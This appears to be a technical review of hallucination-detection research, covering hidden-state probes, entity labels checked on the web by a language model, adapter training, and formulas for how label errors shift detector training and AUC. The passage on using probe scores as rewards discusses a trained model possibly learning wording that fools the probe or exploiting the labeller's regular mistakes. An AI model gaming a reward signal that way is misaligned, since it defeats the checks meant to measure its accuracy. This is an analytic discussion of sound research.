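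Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest that a detector can discard much of the detail in the full block of hidden states. LOTUS reduces each answer to 896 numbers, using the highest and lowest values that each feature takes across the tokens of nine middle layers. It outperformed ACT-ViT, which keeps much more detail about layers and tokens, in six of eight comparisons, but did worse in both TriviaQA comparisons. Keeping the rough order of the tokens improved LOTUS's AUC by no more than 0.004. The comparison doesn't include a regularised linear probe, so it's unclear whether LOTUS is itself more complicated than necessary.

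The SQuAD study has the same gap. Its pooled network averages all the layers, including the weak ones, and probably the padding as well, so it isn't the simple probe that Lee and colleagues recommend. It also seems to have overfitted. Its AUC was 0.953 on 10,000 answers from the training pool, but 0.744 on the test answers. The hierarchical transformer's AUC dropped only from 0.895 to 0.858. Some of the transformer's apparent advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline. Comparing it with a regularised logistic regression on one middle layer, trained on the same labels, would show how much.

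### Reading a signal and changing a model

The team saved Llama's hidden states before training any probe, and Llama's weights never changed. Any pattern the probes use was therefore already there when Llama wrote its answers, and the labels only served to train the probes to detect it. The study's title refers to distilling hallucination signals "into transformer representations", which wrongly suggests that training added something to Llama. Adding a signal to the hidden states would require training the model itself.

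The complexity of the probe affects how much its score reveals about the model. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, used a linear probe for this reason. If a weighted sum can separate the two classes, the information must be readily available in the hidden states. A transformer given all 3,072 hidden states can do much more computation of its own. The model's earliest layers still closely reflect the words of the answer, so the transformer could learn to recognise typical phrasing, as an ordinary text classifier would.

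The signal may also not reflect a model's awareness of its own mistakes. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) ran existing answers through Llama 2 models that hadn't written them. Probes on the resulting hidden states still detected hallucinations, and they worked about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 70-billion-parameter one. Part of what a probe detects must therefore be available to any model that processes the text.

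A probe can detect hallucinations even when changing the signal it reads doesn't correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) added the probe's direction to the hidden states of seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, as they generated text. This technique, called steering, failed to correct hallucinations in any of the seven, although probes on the larger models detected them better than chance. Steering worked much better for Lavi and colleagues, who used it to make models decline to answer. When they added their direction strongly enough, models declined in 96 percent of cases. Unlike correcting an answer, declining doesn't require the model to have learned the correct fact.

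Roy and colleagues also found that measures of the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. For the largest Pythia model, the difference in AUC was 0.157. These measures need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities. Salehmohamed and colleagues didn't include one, so their results don't show whether their probes outperform a measure of Llama's confidence.

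Roy and colleagues think the main advantage of probes is that they can give a score before the first token of the answer appears. *DRIFT* (2026) uses these scores to send uncertain questions to a stronger model, with less than 0.1 percent extra computation. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest that their probes could also give warnings during generation, but they trained and tested them only on complete answers. A score computed before the answer exists can reflect only how risky the question is, so a probe has to read the answer to catch one bad answer among several to the same question.

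## Web-checked labels for single words, and training that changes the model

A long answer can contain dozens of names, dates and numbers, some right and some invented. One label for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are wrong, and a short reference answer covers hardly any of them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model look up each detail on the web. They used the resulting labels to train probes that score every token as it is generated. In some experiments they also trained the model that writes the answer, so that its hidden states would separate right details from wrong ones more clearly.

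### Checking names and dates on the web

The team labelled entities, such as people, places, dates, quantities and citations. *HalluEntity* (2025) had already labelled entities in 157 biographies by GPT-3.5. An entity has clear boundaries in the text, so its label can apply to particular tokens. Earlier fact-checking systems split answers into reworded claims, which no longer line up with the original tokens.

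The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and from a new set about ten times as large. Most of the new prompts are about narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest are requests for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts of landmark American court cases. The team added an instruction to give as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible. This produces many entities to check, but probably also more invented details than ordinary questions would.

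Five open models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, used web search to label each entity in the answers as "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be both real and correct in context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery would fail.

Obeso and colleagues counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a label of 1 means only that Claude couldn't confirm the entity. A correct but obscure name can get the same label as an invented one.

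A program then searched the answer for each entity's exact wording and gave every token in the entity the same label as the entity. It discarded entities it couldn't find, because Claude sometimes "quoted" text that the answer didn't contain. All tokens outside the marked entities counted as good, whether or not Claude had checked them.

Labeling cost about $0.70 per long answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 or so in the main training set. That set also included 3,000 short answers to trivia questions, which a judge had compared with reference answers.

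### Auditing the labels

One person checked 50 entities on the web without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with 84 percent of them. With so few entities, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 92 percent. The check does not measure errors that Claude failed to mark.

The team tested the labeling on planted hallucinations. A language model reworded Wikipedia passages as dialogue, then inserted known errors such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Across 100 texts, Claude marked 729 of the 904 errors (80.6 percent) as entities, all of which received a label of 1. It didn't mark the other 175, so in training they would have counted as correct text.

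Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the entities that the team had left unchanged. It may make more labelling errors on real answers, since the Wikipedia facts in this check are easy to look up. Errors at these rates also affect the test scores, because Claude labelled the long test answers.

As a further check, Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, which raised the probes' AUC by about 0.01. The scores therefore depend little on which of the two models does the labelling. But two models from the same company, using similar search results, may make many of the same mistakes.

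### Learning from labels that are too wide

Half of the marked entities were at most five tokens long, but one in ten had 13 or more. Some of the longer ones were whole phrases, because Claude couldn't always trace an error to a single name or number. For example, a sentence may credit a real senator with blocking a real treaty that he had nothing to do with.

Even a short label can cover more than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, but all the tokens receive a 1. Training a probe to give every one of them a high score would teach it that "born" and "in" are signs of hallucination. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms in their loss:

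L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s).

BCE(y, p) is the usual probe loss for a label y and a score p. The first sum runs over all tokens i, with a weight w_i of 10 inside marked entities and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over the entities s and uses only the highest token score in each.

Suppose the probe gives the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the year is wrong, these are good scores, but the per-token losses still add up to 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32 before weighting. The loss for the maximum is only 0.11, because a hallucinated entity needs just one high score. If the year is right, the loss for the maximum is 2.30, and it becomes small only when all four scores are low.

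Using only the maximum from the start would make training slow and unstable, because each step would correct just one token per entity. The team therefore raised ω from 0 to 1 during training. The probe first learns roughly which tokens matter from the per-token term, and the maximum then lets it focus on the most informative one.

The weights also reduce the harm from errors that Claude missed. A missed error lies outside the marked entities, so the training loss penalizes the probe a tenth as much for flagging it as for flagging a token in a good entity. This penalty disappears as ω approaches 1.

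### Adapters and their side effects

The simplest detector in the study was a linear probe on a layer about 95 percent of the way through the model, and training it did not change the model. To get better separation, the team also trained low-rank adapters, which modify the model's layers and take little compute to train.

A layer multiplies its inputs by large tables of numbers, or weight matrices. An adapter keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller ones,

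W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. An adapter with B of size 4,096 × 32 and A of size 32 × 4,096 has only 262,144, or 1.6 percent as many. The number 32 is the rank, which limits how complex the change can be. Obeso and colleagues put adapters in every layer before the probe and trained them together with the probe. This training changes the hidden states, so a high score no longer shows that the original model represented the difference as clearly.

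The same layers also produce the model's text, so changing them can change its answers. To limit this, the team added a penalty:

L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_penalty.

One version of the penalty is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted and the original model. If π′(v) and π(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v, the divergence at one position is

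KL = Σ_v π′(v) log(π′(v)/π(v)),

which is 0 only when all the probabilities match. The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's reply to the original's, so 50 percent means no change. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
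| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

A strong KL penalty kept 90 percent of the adapters' gain in AUC without measurable harm to the model, and Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL penalty for practical use. But most of the study's experiments, including the one behind its main result, used the weak next-token penalty. With that penalty, the smaller Llama lost about two thirds of the comparisons with its original version.

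### Results on long answers, short answers and mathematics

In the headline result, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B's long answers to LongFact prompts, the probe with adapters 0.90, and semantic entropy 0.71. The table gives AUCs for the same model on four test sets. The training data did not include HealthBench, which consists of medical questions, or MATH, which consists of mathematics problems.

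| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy may be at a disadvantage on long answers. The team cut the text just before each entity, had the model continue it ten times and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. A model can correctly continue a paragraph in several ways, so variation between continuations is a weaker sign of guessing than variation between answers to a trivia question.

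The smaller Llama's results are also closer, though the probe with adapters was ahead on both TriviaQA and MATH. On TriviaQA, token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had an AUC of 0.94, and the linear probe had 0.92. On MATH, semantic entropy and the linear probe both had an AUC of about 0.85.

The AUC of 0.98 on TriviaQA is partly due to how the questions were chosen. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Servedio and colleagues instead kept questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, and their probes were barely better than guessing. Selection probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

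The scoring rule may also have helped, because an entity's score in the tests is the highest score among its tokens, which gives longer entities more chances of a high score. Claude tended to mark longer phrases when an error lay in the relation between real entities, so length may partly predict the label. On MATH, the score is the maximum over the whole solution, and hard problems tend to need longer solutions. Obeso and colleagues don't report how well length alone would predict the labels on either task.

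Finally, the long-answer tests cover only the entities that Claude marked, so they don't measure false alarms on other words or count errors that Claude overlooked. Even among the marked entities on LongFact, the best probe for the larger Llama caught only 72 percent of the hallucinated ones at a threshold that also flagged 10 percent of the correct ones.

In a test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system stopped Llama-3.3-70B's answer and declined as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5. Out of 100 questions, this reduced wrong answers from about 55 to about 9, but it also reduced correct answers from about 21 to about 10.

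### Using labels from one model for another

Web-checked labels are expensive, so it matters whether they are useful beyond the model and type of answer they were made for. On short answers, linear probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 AUC below probes trained on long ones, so the cheaper labels for short trivia answers can't fully replace web-checked labels.

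The labels transfer well between models. A probe with adapters usually had an AUC on another model's text within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B also worked about equally well whether the training answers came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B. Someone building a detector for a new model could therefore start from the published labels.

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) also reports that probes using hidden states from smaller open models generalise to other models' output. Its experiments included models with up to 405 billion parameters.

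Obeso and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the probes detect general features of factual text, but some of those features may not concern truth. Claude labelled the long answers from all five models, so a probe that had learned Claude's labelling mistakes would still score higher because of them when tested on another model's text.

In December 2025, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reused the labels to compare a linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. It also added a term to the loss that gives more weight to difficult tokens and another that discourages high scores across many tokens. On LongFact, the paper reported an AUC of 0.953 for the network and 0.902 for the linear probe. On HealthBench, the linear probe scored slightly higher, with 0.965 compared with 0.955 for the network.

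These figures need some caution because the results table prints the same value for AUC and accuracy in every probe row, and the two measures would rarely match. The LongFact values can't both be accuracies, because combined with the reported precision and recall, they would imply that 18 percent of the tokens were hallucinated in the linear probe's test and 9 percent in the network's, though both used the same dataset. The values are more likely AUCs that someone copied into the accuracy column by mistake. They are also calculated over single tokens instead of entities, so they aren't comparable with the AUCs of the original study.

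### Training a model and a detector together

Obeso and colleagues mostly treated changes in the model's behaviour as an unwanted side effect, but noticed that some might be useful. Adapted models seemed more cautious when the penalty was weak and the probe was on the last layer. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B still named the wrong referee for a match but added that it couldn't confirm the name. The team had only a few such examples and didn't measure how common they were.

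Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, deliberately trained for this kind of change. Their criterion was faithfulness to supplied passages. They took Wikipedia facts whose sources were dated after 23 May 2024, so that the models couldn't have learned them in training, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions about them. For about half of the questions, the passages contained the answer. For the rest, they supplied only similar but irrelevant text.

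Four models answered all 4,623 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported tokens. One person checked 100 answers, and Gemini's labels had an F1 of 0.954 when scored against that person's labels. The check compared labels for whole answers, so it doesn't show how accurately Gemini marked individual tokens.

The detector was a small neural network on a middle layer, trained together with adapters on the sum of two losses:

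L = L_next token + λ L_detection, with λ = 1.

This training has no KL penalty or anything else to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The table shows how Llama 2 7B's answers changed, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Trained with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, all questions | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
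| Hallucinated, answer in the passages | 43.0% | 60.9% | 15.5% |
| Hallucinated, answer missing | 70.9% | 26.8% | 11.1% |
| Declined to answer | 23.0% | 66.6% | 45.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama decline to answer more than half of the questions, although only half lacked an answer. Joint training brought that share close to half and reduced both kinds of hallucination. The effect was much smaller on the newer Qwen3-4B, whose hallucination rate fell from 5.6 to 3.6 percent.

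Ridder and colleagues credit the improvement to clearer separation in the hidden states. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two kinds of training appear to have used different texts. Training the detector requires answers that contain hallucinations, and the reference answers have none. Training on the same answers without the detection loss would show how much the detector contributed. Ridder and colleagues also didn't test whether the model had become worse at other tasks, which was a serious problem for the lightly penalised adapters in the earlier study.

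They tested one of those earlier probes, a version with a KL penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, on questions with and without supplied text. When the text contradicted common knowledge, the earlier probe had an AUC of 0.85 and their own detector 0.94. Without any text, the earlier probe did better, with 0.72 against 0.69. The models differ too, but the pattern fits the labels, since the earlier probe learned from facts on the web and their detector learned from agreement with a passage.

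### Using a probe's scores as a reward

A probe can also supply a model's training signal without being trained alongside the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the longer LongFact prompt set with Gemma-3-12B and new labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe finds the entities in an answer, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags an entity, the model must keep, withdraw or correct the statement.

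Two more probes, trained to reproduce Gemini's verdicts, score the withdrawals and corrections. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as rewards, making high-scoring responses more likely. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Without probes at the time of use, the trained model produced only 10 percent fewer hallucinations than the original. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added 35 points to the reduction, and the corrections themselves added 13. These figures depend on generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged entity and choosing among them by the probes' scores.

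The reduction doesn't seem to come from the model saying less. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable entities on average without the corrections, compared with 63.6 for the original model. The trained model's results on ten standard benchmarks were nearly unchanged, except for a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on MMLU.

Unlike the probes in Obeso and colleagues' tests, the monitoring probes also had to work without entities marked in advance. The hallucination probe had an AUC of 0.94 on segments that Gemini had marked. When the probes had to find the segments in the trained model's answers themselves, they caught 56 percent of the hallucinations with a precision of 0.85.

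A model rewarded for a probe's score may learn to raise the score without correcting the error. Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so that the trained model couldn't earn a higher reward just by changing its own hidden states. It could still learn wording that misleads the probe. Gemini's verdicts on the corrections improved during training, which suggests that this wasn't the main effect. The team checked samples by hand, but the automatic final evaluation used the same labelling procedure as the probes' training data. If the model had learned to exploit one of Gemini's regular mistakes, that evaluation would have counted it as an improvement.

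## What wrong labels do to training and to test scores

Wrong labels in the training data change what a detector learns, and wrong labels in the test data change its reported score. When label errors are random, meaning that their probability depends at most on whether the answer is truly hallucinated, simple formulas give the size of both effects. The formulas are also a useful baseline for real labellers, because a score that departs from them suggests that the errors aren't random in this sense.

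### Random errors in the training labels

Call the two flip rates a and b. The labeller marks a share a of the good answers as hallucinated and a share b of the hallucinated answers as good. Now take all the answers that have a particular hidden state, and let p be the share of them that are truly hallucinated. The labeller marks (1 − b)p of the answers as hallucinated correctly and a(1 − p) by mistake, so the share with a label of 1 is

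q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

A probe trained on these labels learns to estimate q instead of p. If a + b is below 1, q rises whenever p does, so the probe still ranks the answers in the right order. If a + b is above 1, q falls as p rises, so the order reverses. If a + b equals 1, q is the same for every answer, and the probe can learn nothing from the labels.

The scores themselves do change. With a = 0.158 and b = 0.194, for example, q = 0.158 + 0.648p. An answer that is certainly good gets a score of 0.158, and one that is certainly hallucinated gets 0.806. Read as probabilities of hallucination, these scores are too high for good answers and too low for hallucinated ones. The usual threshold of 0.5 is barely affected, because an answer with an even chance of being hallucinated gets 0.482.

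Unequal flip rates distort the threshold more than equal ones do. In the experiments by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5 mini with the short faithfulness prompt flagged 53 percent of the factually correct answers and missed 3 percent of the hallucinated ones. If those errors had been random, an answer with probability p of being hallucinated would have had probability q = 0.53 + 0.44p of being labelled hallucinated. A detector trained on the labels would score every answer above 0.5 and flag all of them, even if it ranked them perfectly. Choosing a new threshold using some correctly labelled answers would fix this.

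All this assumes unlimited training examples. With a limited number, random errors also blur the ranking, and the average hidden states μ₁ and μ₀ of the two classes show by how much. Let u be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong and v the share of "good" labels that are wrong. The answers labelled hallucinated then have an average hidden state of (1 − u)μ₁ + uμ₀, and those labelled good have vμ₁ + (1 − v)μ₀. The difference between the two averages is

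(1 − u − v)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Wrong labels therefore shorten the difference without changing its direction. The chance variation in the averages doesn't shrink with it, so finding the direction takes more examples. Suppose that 20 percent of the answers are truly hallucinated and the flip rates are 0.158 and 0.194 again. Then u is 0.44, v is 0.05, and the difference is about half its true length. Estimating the direction as precisely as with correct labels would take roughly three times as many examples.

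A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise wrong labels, so regularisation should matter more with automatic labels than with carefully made ones.

### Random errors in the test labels

Researchers compute AUC from pairs of answers with opposite labels. Let A be the detector's true AUC. Each label in a pair can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| What the two answers really are | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector's order matches the labels |
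|---|---|---|
| One hallucinated and one good, as labelled | (1 − u)(1 − v) | A |
| Both hallucinated | (1 − u)v | 0.5 |
| Both good | u(1 − v) | 0.5 |
| One hallucinated and one good, with the labels swapped | uv | 1 − A |

When both answers belong to the same class and the errors are random, the detector has no reason to score one above the other, so the chance is 0.5. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up gives

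measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − u − v)(A − 0.5).

This is the same factor that shrank the difference between the averages, and it applies equally to every detector tested on the same labels. Random errors therefore bring all the scores closer to 0.5 but don't change which detector comes first. If the factor is one half, a true lead of 0.04 shows up as 0.02, which may be impossible to distinguish from chance on a small test set.

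The loss is greatest when hallucinations are rare. If nearly all the answers are good, a labeller that wrongly flags 15.8 percent of the good ones produces a few false positives for every real hallucination, so u is large even though the flip rate is modest.

### A ceiling for the web-checked labels

The rates of 0.158 and 0.194 come from Obeso and colleagues' test of their web-checked labels, in which Claude wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities and missed 19.4% of planted errors. They note that labelling errors limit how well a detector can appear to do. They don't quantify the limit, but the formula gives an estimate. The table shows the AUC that a test would give for a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 and for a perfect detector.

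| Truly hallucinated | True AUC 0.90, both error rates | Perfect detector, both error rates | True AUC 0.90, false positives only | Perfect detector, false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

With both label error rates, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 scores only 0.70 when 20 percent of the entities are hallucinated. Even a perfect detector can't score above about 0.82, whatever share of the entities is hallucinated. Yet the reported AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact were above that limit, at 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.90 for the probe with adapters.

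The long-answer tests score only the entities that Claude marked, which resolves part of the contradiction. Claude missed planted errors only by leaving them unmarked, so the share of hallucinated entities with a wrong label should be close to zero in these tests. The last two columns of the table therefore apply, and the ceiling is higher.

The reported scores are still hard to reach with these false positives. A perfect detector would get an AUC of 0.90 only if about 40 percent of the marked entities were truly hallucinated. The probe with adapters reached 0.93 on the larger set of prompts, and a perfect detector would need a share of 48 percent to match that. The real probes aren't perfect, so they would need higher shares.

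One possible explanation is that the 15.8 percent rate for Wikipedia text doesn't apply to the models' own answers. If rewording the passages introduced mistakes, some of Claude's apparent false alarms may have been correct, though the researchers saw no sign of this. But Wikipedia facts should be easier to check than those in ordinary answers, so the rate for the models' answers would be higher than 15.8 percent, making the puzzle harder to explain.

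The other explanation is that the probes share some of Claude's errors, such as flagging correct but obscure names, and these errors count as correct because Claude also labelled the test answers. The formula ignores this possibility because it assumes that a detector's scores are unrelated to the labelling errors. Both explanations may be partly right. Careful human labels for a few hundred of the test entities would show how much each contributes.

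### Careful labels and four kinds of wrong ones

Researchers can measure these effects directly with Trivia+, a collection of answers that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026. It has careful human labels for each answer and four alternative sets of labels that contain errors.

The questions and documents come from five existing datasets, including medical articles and web searches. To find enough hallucinations, the team kept questions on which the largest of the three answering models, an unnamed commercial one, had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. Only 18.4 percent of that model's answers were hallucinated. A labeller that flagged every answer below that cutoff as a hallucination would have been wrong on about four in five of this model's answers.

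Annotators gave each sentence one of four labels: supported by the document, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary, for remarks that make no relevant claim. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. If there was no clear majority, the team added two more votes, and then another two if needed. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the team dropped the annotators whose votes seemed least reliable and collected three votes per sentence. A single hallucinated sentence makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. In the team's example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg counts as hallucinated because it gives a casualty figure that isn't in the document. Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 were hallucinated.

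Even these labels can't be fully correct. Where three people had voted independently, their agreement was only 0.46 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The team measured annotators' accuracy at 77 percent after training. If three annotators are each this accurate and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time. Removing the weakest annotators should have raised this figure, but the scores below still measure agreement with good but imperfect labels.

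The four sets of wrong labels imitate different problems:

- Judge labels are the verdicts of a commercial language model, which was right on 74.9 percent of the answers.
- Dissenting-annotator labels use all the votes in which one or more randomly chosen annotators disagreed with the final label. They imitate gaps in an annotator's training.
- Dissenting-vote labels replace randomly chosen final labels with a vote that disagreed. They imitate poor quality control.
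- Random flips reverse a random share of the final labels.

Chen and colleagues give an error rate of 15 percent for all four, but the judge's accuracy implies that about 25 percent of its labels are wrong. They don't explain the difference. The judge may have done better on the training answers, or the team may have mixed its labels with correct ones.

### Test scores under wrong labels

The table shows how the reported F1 of five detectors changes with the test labels. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt. The few-shot judge uses the same prompt plus three examples that the judge got wrong, and the rewritten judge uses a version of that prompt improved by an automatic tool. The sampling check also uses Claude. The trained detector is Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on careful labels in this comparison.

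| Test labels | Sampling check | Judge | Few-shot judge | Rewritten judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Judge | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting votes | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

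Random flips lower every score, as the theory predicts. For accuracy, the prediction is simple. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a detector agrees with the new labels when it was right and the label stayed, or when it was wrong and the label flipped, so

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

With e = 0.15, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.674 for the judge, 0.667 for the few-shot judge and 0.653 for the rewritten one. The published values are 0.664, 0.656 and 0.648. The accuracy of the sampling check and the trained detector fell much further than predicted, to 0.578 and 0.605. These two produce scores instead of verdicts, and the team chose the threshold with the best F1 on each set of test labels. The threshold with the best F1 on the flipped labels can give poor accuracy.

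Judge labels have the opposite effect. They raise the few-shot judge's F1 from 0.692 to 0.929 and its accuracy from 0.738 to 0.930, although its verdicts are the same. The model that produced the labels is almost certainly the judge in the table, because the two have identical accuracy and the table omits the labeling model's score on its own labels. The accuracy of 0.930 therefore measures how often one model gives the same verdict under two similar prompts.

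The published accuracies also show how many errors the judge and the few-shot judge share. The judge was wrong on 25.1 percent of the answers and the few-shot judge on 26.2 percent. Since they agreed on 93.0 percent, both must have been wrong on the same 22 percent. The few-shot judge therefore repeated almost nine in ten of the judge's mistakes, and the test counted each repeated mistake as a success. If their errors had been unrelated within each class, they would have agreed on about 63 percent of the answers.

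The trained detector's F1 also rises, from 0.663 to 0.708, even though its accuracy falls from 0.727 to 0.685. The judge labels about 47 percent of answers as hallucinated, compared with 35 percent in the careful labels, and a higher share of hallucinated labels makes a high F1 easier to get. A detector that flags everything would score 0.52 on the careful labels and 0.64 on the judge's, so the trained detector's lead over that baseline shrinks from 0.14 to 0.07. Someone who had only the judge's labels would conclude that prompting is far better than training, but the difference on the careful labels is 0.03.

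The errors based on human disagreement fall in between. Chen and colleagues suggest that these errors affect difficult answers, which the detectors also often get wrong, so some of the effects cancel. The accuracies support the claim about difficult answers. If exactly 15 percent of the labels changed, the judge had been wrong on 42 percent of the answers affected by dissenting annotators and 36 percent of those affected by dissenting votes, compared with 25 percent overall. But the cancelling is far from complete for dissenting votes, which lowered every F1 score by 0.03 to 0.06. They lowered the trained detector's score slightly more than random flips did.

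### Training on the same errors

The training experiment kept the careful test labels and changed only the labels the detector learned from. F1 changed by at most 0.014 for the few-shot and rewritten judges. They see only a few labelled examples in the prompt, so wrong labels have little effect on them. The trained detector's F1 fell by slightly more.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
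| Careful | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Judge | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Dissenting votes | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

The paper contradicts itself about what these results mean. According to its introduction, errors tied to particular answers significantly hinder detection, but random errors do not. The discussion of the results reports no significant difference between the two kinds. By F1, the discussion is right, since random flips produced the lowest score. Accuracy partly supports the introduction, because random flips left it unchanged and the other three kinds of error lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04.

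Neither pattern is strong enough to settle the question. The test set has 645 answers, so a single accuracy has a standard error of almost 0.02. The comparison is harder still because the team chose the threshold with the best F1 on the test labels, which were correct. That choice compensates for the shift in scores that random label errors cause, so the table leaves out one of the main effects of those errors. A user who had to set the threshold with the same wrong labels could lose more accuracy.

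The experiment also provides little evidence about probes. The trained detector is a language model with low-rank adapters that reads the document, question and answer as text, so the results can't show which labelling errors a probe could learn from hidden states.

### Random and rule-made errors in older text classifiers

Chen and colleagues based their expectation about patterned errors on *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), a study of topic and sentiment labels. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on wrong labels and tested it on correct ones. On English news stories sorted into four topics, accuracy dropped by only about 10 percent when they replaced 70 percent of the training labels at random. On Hausa news, where simple rules had produced the labels and half the labels were wrong, performance dropped by up to 35 percent.

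The first result is possible because there are four topics. With 70 percent random errors, 30 percent of the labels are still right and each of the three wrong topics gets about 23 percent, so the right topic remains the most common label for any kind of story. Hallucination labels have only two values, so flipping 70 percent of them would put a + b above 1 and train a detector to predict the opposite of the correct label.

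The rules for labelling the Hausa stories used lists of names, so a story that mentioned an African country or its capital could get the label "Africa" whatever it was about. BERT can learn such a rule from the text as easily as it can learn the topic. Zhu and colleagues found evidence of this in the training loss. When the errors were random, BERT had a much higher loss on wrongly labelled stories than on correctly labelled ones at the end of training, and the loss alone could identify the wrong labels with an AUC above 0.90. When the errors came from rules, the two groups were much harder to tell apart by their loss.

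The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two kinds of error come from different datasets. The English dataset had 108,000 training stories, while the Hausa dataset had only 2,045 and was used with a multilingual version of BERT. Having less data, in a language less represented in the model's pretraining, could account for part of the larger drop on Hausa. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) nevertheless treats BERT's resistance to random errors as established and tests only more realistic errors.

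In the 2022 study, BERT first learned the general pattern and then memorised the wrong labels, so it mattered when training stopped. Zhu and colleagues decided when to stop by checking accuracy on a validation set that contained the same kinds of errors as the training data. This was often good enough, and the result should carry over to detectors. The AUC formula suggests why it works for random errors. The measured score rises and falls with the true one, so the version of a detector with the best measured score also has the best true score, apart from chance variation. There is no such guarantee with patterned errors, because a detector can raise its validation score by learning them. Four established methods of handling wrong labels didn't help much, improving on plain training by less than 4 percent for random errors and 1.5 percent for rule-made ones.

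### A method that hardly uses its labels

Some detectors appear to be immune to label errors. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose one that works from token entropy. They first collect the entropies of all the tokens in answers labelled good. With F₀(z) for the share of these entropies that are no higher than z, a new answer's score is

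√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy)).

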